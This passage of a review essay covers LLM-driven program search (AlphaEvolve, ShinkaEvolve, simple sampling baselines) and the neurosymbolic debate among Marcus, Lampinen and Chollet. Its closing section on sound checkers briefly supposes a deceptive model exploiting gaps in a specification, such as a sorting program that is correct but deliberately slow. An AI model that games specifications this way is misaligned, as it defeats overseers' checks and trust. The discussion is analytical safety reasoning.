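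Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon removed this drawback. Their paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transforms AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one that uses only rational numbers. They also note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result, which weakens the claim that AlphaEvolve was first. A follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), presents a version with smaller numerical errors.

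The data-centre result includes a rare comparison with a neural network that makes the decisions itself. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to a deep reinforcement learning system because the rule performed better and engineers could read, debug and predict it. The rule's explicit structure doesn't seem to have reduced its capability here, although Novikov and colleagues don't give the other system's score.

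The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests of versions with main components removed, on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. In the "no evolution" version, the model saw the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse than the full system on both problems, as did a version without background information in the prompt. Using only a small language model also worsened results on matrix multiplication. These tests favour evolution, but they cover two problems that the team chose, with three runs of each setting.

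### Open versions, and models that learn as they search

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so others built their own versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports beating AlphaEvolve's 26-circle packing with fewer than 150 programs, in a run that cost about $12.

Some of these records depend on how strictly the scoring program checks for overlaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve allows none, while ShinkaEvolve allows 10<sup>−7</sup> and OpenEvolve 10<sup>−6</sup>. ShinkaEvolve leads AlphaEvolve by about 0.00012. Shrinking the radius of all 26 circles by 10<sup>−7</sup> would remove any overlap and lower its score by at most 0.0000026, so ShinkaEvolve would still lead.

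*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. These results suggest that search design can matter, but the system's developers made the comparison themselves.

Other methods, such as ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, keep training the model on the problem at hand, with the programs' scores as rewards. AlphaProof also trained on the problems it was solving at the 2024 Olympiad. TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), uses an open model, and its developers report new records on almost every problem they tried. It did significantly better than ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget. The developers argue that learning has often overtaken search on hard problems, as in Go.

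*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to give strategic advice, which a larger model turns into programs without being trained further. This could be much more effective than training the model that writes the programs, and it avoids the expense of training the large model.

### How well does plain sampling do?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve against two much simpler methods, plain sampling and sequential sampling, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, picks three working ones at random regardless of how good they are, and puts them in the prompt for the next batch to build on.

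Each method had $20 per problem, the same prompt, and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. A higher number is better on all five of these problems:

| Problem | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Placing 11 points in a triangle to avoid small triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
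| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Across all nine problems, plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling, which shows the model some earlier programs, won four, tied two and lost three. So plain sampling was competitive but slightly behind, and sequential sampling was enough to match ShinkaEvolve. Choosing the best programs as parents, the step that most resembles natural selection, had no clear additional benefit.

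The simple methods were also faster because they can run many programs in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have decided several of these comparisons. But Gideoni and colleagues had adjusted its settings to improve its results. They also had little reason to make it look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI, the company behind it, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

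Results in other fields were mixed. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both simple methods. Feedback seems to matter most on tasks where the first draft usually fails to run.

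The kissing-number problem is the best remaining argument for a longer search. None of the $20 runs came close to AlphaEvolve's lower bound of 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap may not be due to its evolutionary method. But in AlphaEvolve's own ablation, evolution helped on this kind of problem, where improving a known construction is easier than inventing one in a single attempt.

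Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold with larger budgets. They cite AlphaProof Nexus, whose simplest agent matched the full system on nine Erdős problems but cost more on two of them.

Later researchers have started to use plain sampling as a standard comparison. *ExpEvolve* (2026) tests its system against ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling. It also tests a version of sequential sampling that gives the model a running summary of what recent programs have shown, which should help separate the summary's value from that of the rest of the system.

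### The setup often matters more than the search

People decide what the model knows at the start, which solutions its programs can express, and how the computer scores them. Gideoni and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the search methods the same.

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known score in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little advice. The expert prompt made plain and sequential sampling perform worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

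Plain sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best score with 1,000 samples when the researchers supplied code that finds the exact best radii for any fixed set of circle centres. The model then only had to find good positions for the centres. The code solves a standard type of problem called a linear program. It maximises the sum of the radii, provided that no two radii add up to more than the distance between their centres and no radius exceeds the distance from its circle's centre to the nearest side.

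The clearest case is an "uncertainty inequality", which limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few numbers in a formula that mathematicians published in 2017. All three methods in the 2026 study also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more terms in the formula and rescaled it to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than any search had made with the original formula.

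Gideoni and colleagues list the papers on three newer systems, ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, among those in which the compared systems used different prompts. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from better prompts rather than from better search or training.

The amount of human work required varies widely. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and usually needed at most a few hours to set each one up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Setup is quick for a known problem with an obvious score, but researchers often realize what they should have asked for only after they see a bad answer.

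### When is a stronger model worth paying for?

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the cheapest way to beat the published record, with a total model cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using the strong model alone, possibly because the weaker one produced more varied ideas.

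The programs can also do much of the searching. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution instead of stating one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and could try millions of possibilities after a single call to the model. A circle-packing program from *EvoAlloc* (2026), for example, tries several starting layouts, moves the centres at random, refines them step by step, and solves for the best radii. Even plain sampling therefore involves plenty of explicit search inside the programs that the model writes.

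Such programs can be hard to interpret, especially when the final answer comes from a chain of them, each improving on the last. The solution itself is still easy to check.

### What if a computer can't score the answer?

All these methods need a score that a computer can calculate. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply working code and the measures for judging it. Novikov and colleagues call the need for a computable score the system's main limitation, because it excludes experiments that people must do by hand.

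The score should also show how close a failed attempt came. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof is either complete or not, whereas a circle packing can get slightly better. AlphaProof Nexus addressed this by having a model rank unfinished proofs, which made the search rely on the model's judgment.

When scores are noisy, a search can select programs that were only lucky. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods write programs that call a small language model up to ten times to answer a competition question. Each method chose the program that scored best on about 90 answers. On new questions, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, and every chosen program did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the most promising programs before choosing one largely fixed the problem,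 even for plain sampling.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) tries to replace the numerical score with a model that judges which of two programs is better. This could extend the method to tasks where people can compare answers but can't score them. In one circle-packing test, with the small model Qwen3-8B as both writer and judge, the best total radius, 2.26, came from a version that used the full reward instead of pairwise judgments.

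## How much of the winning systems is explicit, and who gets the credit?

People on opposite sides of the argument about symbols often claim the same successes. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought AI would need to rely heavily on symbolic methods, Scientific American reports. The computer scientist Richard Sutton disagrees. He has argued since 2019 that systems relying on computing power, search and learning keep overtaking systems that people build their own knowledge into, so adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is probably a mistake. His objection applies much more to a hand-made puzzle language than to a model that writes Python without being told to.

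Three systems are good test cases for these views. OpenAI's 2025 model reached Olympiad gold working only in text. Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent, solved every problem on the 2025 Putnam in Lean. The ARChitects won the 2024 ARC competition with a network that predicted grids directly.

### Marcus: a model that runs code is a hybrid

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for hybrid AI for about thirty years because he thinks neural networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic systems generalise well but learn badly. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counts a language model as neurosymbolic whenever it calls a code interpreter. He cites an Apple study in which models had to solve the Towers of Hanoi without code and failed with eight discs, which take 255 moves. Another group got much better results by having models write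 a program. He also points to xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, where tools greatly raised the score on a hard general exam, while extra training brought diminishing returns. The tools may have included more than Python, so running code may not explain the whole gain.

Numina-Lean-Agent fits Marcus's view well, because a proof counts as finished only when Lean verifies it. However, much of the agent's improvement came from better informal reasoning. It solved far more Putnam problems once it also had a model drafting proofs in English.

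The Olympiad gold, announced the same month as Marcus's essay, is harder for him to explain. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team describes using general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than formal verification tools. That account weakens a reply Marcus could make, that symbolic methods contributed during training, since he also counts rule-based programs that generate training data. The ARChitects' network gives his argument little support either. Ordinary code rotated its practice grids, but nearly every neural network would be neurosymbolic by that standard.

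Marcus has since widened his definition of neurosymbolic. After Claude Code's source code leaked, he called the agent neurosymbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, partly because one 3,167-line file contains 486 branch points, where fixed rules determine what the program does next. Every commercial model runs inside software with fixed rules, so their presence can't explain why one model beats another. A commenter on one of Marcus's posts objects that attaching a lookup table to a language model hardly makes it neurosymbolic.

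Belle and Marcus (2026) are more careful in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

The narrower claim, that symbolic tools improve language models, could be tested by running the same model with and without an interpreter, on the same budget, on problems that need long, exact calculations. If the interpreter made no difference, Marcus would be wrong about something important. The ARC experiment in which direct prediction beat program writing doesn't settle the question, because it required the model to answer with a program instead of letting it choose when to use one.

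### Lampinen: symbols are tools that a network learns to use

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks hybrid AI has the relationship between symbols and neural networks backwards. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), an essay on the blog infinitefaculty, he argues that people are not naturally good at formal reasoning. They write symbols down to break a hard inference into easy steps, and with practice they learn to do some of these steps mentally. A child who has done enough long multiplication on paper can eventually multiply small numbers in their head, though not perfectly.

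In Lampinen's first study, people tried to infer general rules of group theory, a branch of algebra, from a few worked examples, and scored near chance on the formal questions. He adds that professional mathematicians also make many mistakes, which would be surprising if their thinking followed strict symbolic rules. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly was some of the best evidence that minds are symbolic systems, but modern neural networks show similar abilities.

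All three test cases fit Lampinen's view, although one of his arguments from them is weak. He says Google DeepMind did better at the Olympiad when it stopped requiring its system to reason in Lean. But the 2025 system also used a newer language model and faced different problems, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of removing Lean.

Numina-Lean-Agent learned to use Lean much as a person does. Lampinen is asking where a system's intelligence lies, and he considers a final formal check irrelevant to that question. Marcus is asking which combination works best, so the two are partly answering different questions. Both think a model should have Python.

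Geometry fits Lampinen's view least well, because HAGeo outscored AlphaGeometry there without a neural network. He could reasonably reply that people wrote HAGeo's rules for one narrow field. It would be strong evidence against his view if a system with a fixed symbolic core did as well across mathematics and stayed ahead as language models improved.

### Chollet: reasoning in text is a search for programs

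In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet describes an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. In his account, a prompt retrieves one program, but the model can't combine several into a new one for an unfamiliar task. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $26 a puzzle, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet suggests, in what he calls speculation, that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each a set of instructions in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising.

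He also gave two reasons why o3 fell short of the program search he had recommended. First, its instructions were in English, so a model had to judge them instead of running them to see whether they worked, and that judgment might fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, learning to write and judge such instructions depended on reasoning examples that human experts had labelled.

NVIDIA's Olympiad system, which writes, judges and revises proofs in English, does roughly what Chollet described. It also confirms his worry about judgment, since its models unanimously gave full marks to an invalid proof. His point about human labels holds up less well, because other models wrote most of the examples used to train NVIDIA's first specialist model to write and judge proofs, although those models had learned from human text.

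Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power. Later models passed 90% without running a program, so judging ideas in text was much less of a handicap on these puzzles than he expected.

His account also covers the other two cases. Numina-Lean-Agent can execute its attempts, and ARC Prize's article describes test-time training, the ARChitects' method, as another way to recombine knowledge. An account that fits every successful system is hard to refute. One could test it by limiting a model to a few words of reasoning on puzzles it has never seen. If the model did just as well, a search through text couldn't explain its success. GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to none hints at this, but Astra could still keep notes over many turns.

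Chollet still favors executable programs. In his preferred design, as The Decoder describes it, a network extracts reusable pieces of code from a large amount of data and stores them in a library. For each new task, the network picks out promising pieces, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. None of the leading ARC-AGI-2 systems works this way. In its announcement of a research summit in October 2026, ARC Prize described frontier systems as increasingly "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic".

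### Can a network absorb the programs?

A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 post about ARC, in which GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs, suggested that the Python might be temporary. The proposal amounts to this:

1. Run a program search and save the successful programs with their input and output grids.
2. Train a language model on sequences that contain an input grid, a program and an output grid.
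3. Give the model a new puzzle. It writes a program and then predicts the output itself, without running anything.
4. Train it to leave out the program too.

The result would be an end-to-end model that got its ability from program search. The commenter asked how to classify AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves and can beat professionals without tree search. On the scale used here, the network would have explicit structure only in training.

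NVARC's winning 2025 ARC system is partial evidence for the argument, since it was trained on synthetic puzzles and then predicted grids directly. OpenAI's Olympiad model is not clear evidence either way, because its team did not describe using formal tools. The absorption of Lean is still incomplete, since GPT-5.4 needed Lean's feedback and a coding agent's other tools to solve some problems.

The decisive test of distillation would use cases larger than those in training. For example, a network might learn to fill holes in small shapes from thousands of runs of a hole-filling program. On a long, winding shape, the program would still be exact, but the network might get wrong which cells connect to the edge. Distillation would have worked if accuracy held up as the shapes grew, whereas a collapse like the one on the Towers of Hanoi would show that the network had learned only an approximation.

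Successful distillation would recover the capability lost to explicit structure, but it would do so by replacing that structure with another neural network. People who wanted readable programs for safety would no longer have them.

### Where the structure sits

The systems below appear roughly in order of how much of their final answer depends on explicit structure. Several have explicit structure in more than one place.

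| System | Place of the explicit structure | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | None when it runs | How it found each proof |
| NVARC | Training | Which rule it applied to a puzzle |
| The Duck (ARC-AGI-3) | Tool | Why it chose each action |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Checker, mainly after the search | How the agents reached the argument |
| Poetiq's harness | Checker and output | Why the model guessed a particular program |
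| Numina-Lean-Agent | Tool, checker and output | Why it chose its plan |
| AlphaProof | Training, checker and output | Why it preferred one tactic to another |
| AlphaEvolve | Checker and output | Why the model made an edit, and sometimes how the program works |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Training and deciding search | Why it added a particular point |
| Tufts robot | Deciding search | How the controller moves the arm |
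| HAGeo | Deciding search | No learned part |

Nine of these 11 systems use explicit structure when they run, and a neural network makes the proposals in seven of those nine. The explicit part mostly checks the proposals or records the result, although AlphaGeometry 2's engine also derives the steps of the proof. Only the Tufts planner and HAGeo choose the main steps by written rules, and both work in small, precisely defined domains. Marcus acknowledges in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the Tufts system is purpose-built, and says he would like a general system that works out what structure each task needs.

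### A checkable output is not a readable mechanism

In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, says that neurosymbolic AI might suit military or medical decisions because people can understand the symbolic part. But in most of the systems above, the symbolic part doesn't explain why the network made its proposal.

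A recent result on the Jacobian conjecture shows the difference. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns functions that move points according to polynomial formulas, such as the function that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo the function. In the example, the determinant is always 1, and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the move.

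In July 2026 a language model found a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Readers can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same place. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, says this check was quick and straightforward. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Lampinen, thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a construction. The formula doesn't show how the model found it, so readers can check the output but can't read the mechanism that produced it.

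Explicit code isn't necessarily readable. In a footnote, Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", and few people could follow 13 million lines of Lean.

Readability helps most when the explicit output replaces the network. For example, AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres makes decisions without the language model that wrote it. In a coding agent, an opaque network still chooses each action.

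### Is a sound checker enough?

One reply is that nobody needs to understand the proposer if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an output that violates the specification. If people also use only accepted outputs, and the specification rules out everything they want to avoid, even a model trying to deceive them can at worst fail to produce an acceptable answer. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to deploy only proven code relies on this reasoning. The reasoning works well for mathematics, because readers who understand a theorem's formal statement can trust its Lean proof whoever or whatever wrote it.

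Belle and Marcus write that almost all applications lack an exhaustive formal description, and that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. They support hybrid AI but say it offers no "magic solution for trustworthiness".

Everyday rules have too many exceptions to formalize well. Cyc, the common-sense database, has a rule that people love their children, but some don't. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Nature that because of such exceptions, trying to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea. In an example from the same article, GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language, but wrote that the date touched the object. Current models make fewer such errors, but in one benchmark even people got about half of their specifications for short programs wrong.

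An untrustworthy proposer also makes gaps in a specification more dangerous. Suppose the specification for a sorting program covers only its output. A model could supply a program that sorts correctly but takes a year on certain inputs, and the proof would still be valid. An honest programmer would probably avoid this without being told, but a model with other aims could look for such gaps.

A sound checker is therefore enough where people can state everything that matters, as they can for a theorem and some small programs. Elsewhere it can still guarantee particular properties, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. Whether a medical assistant gives good advice or a household robot behaves sensibly around a toddler depends on much that nobody has written down. Those tasks also require testing, limits on what the system can do, or some understanding of the network that makes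 the proposals.
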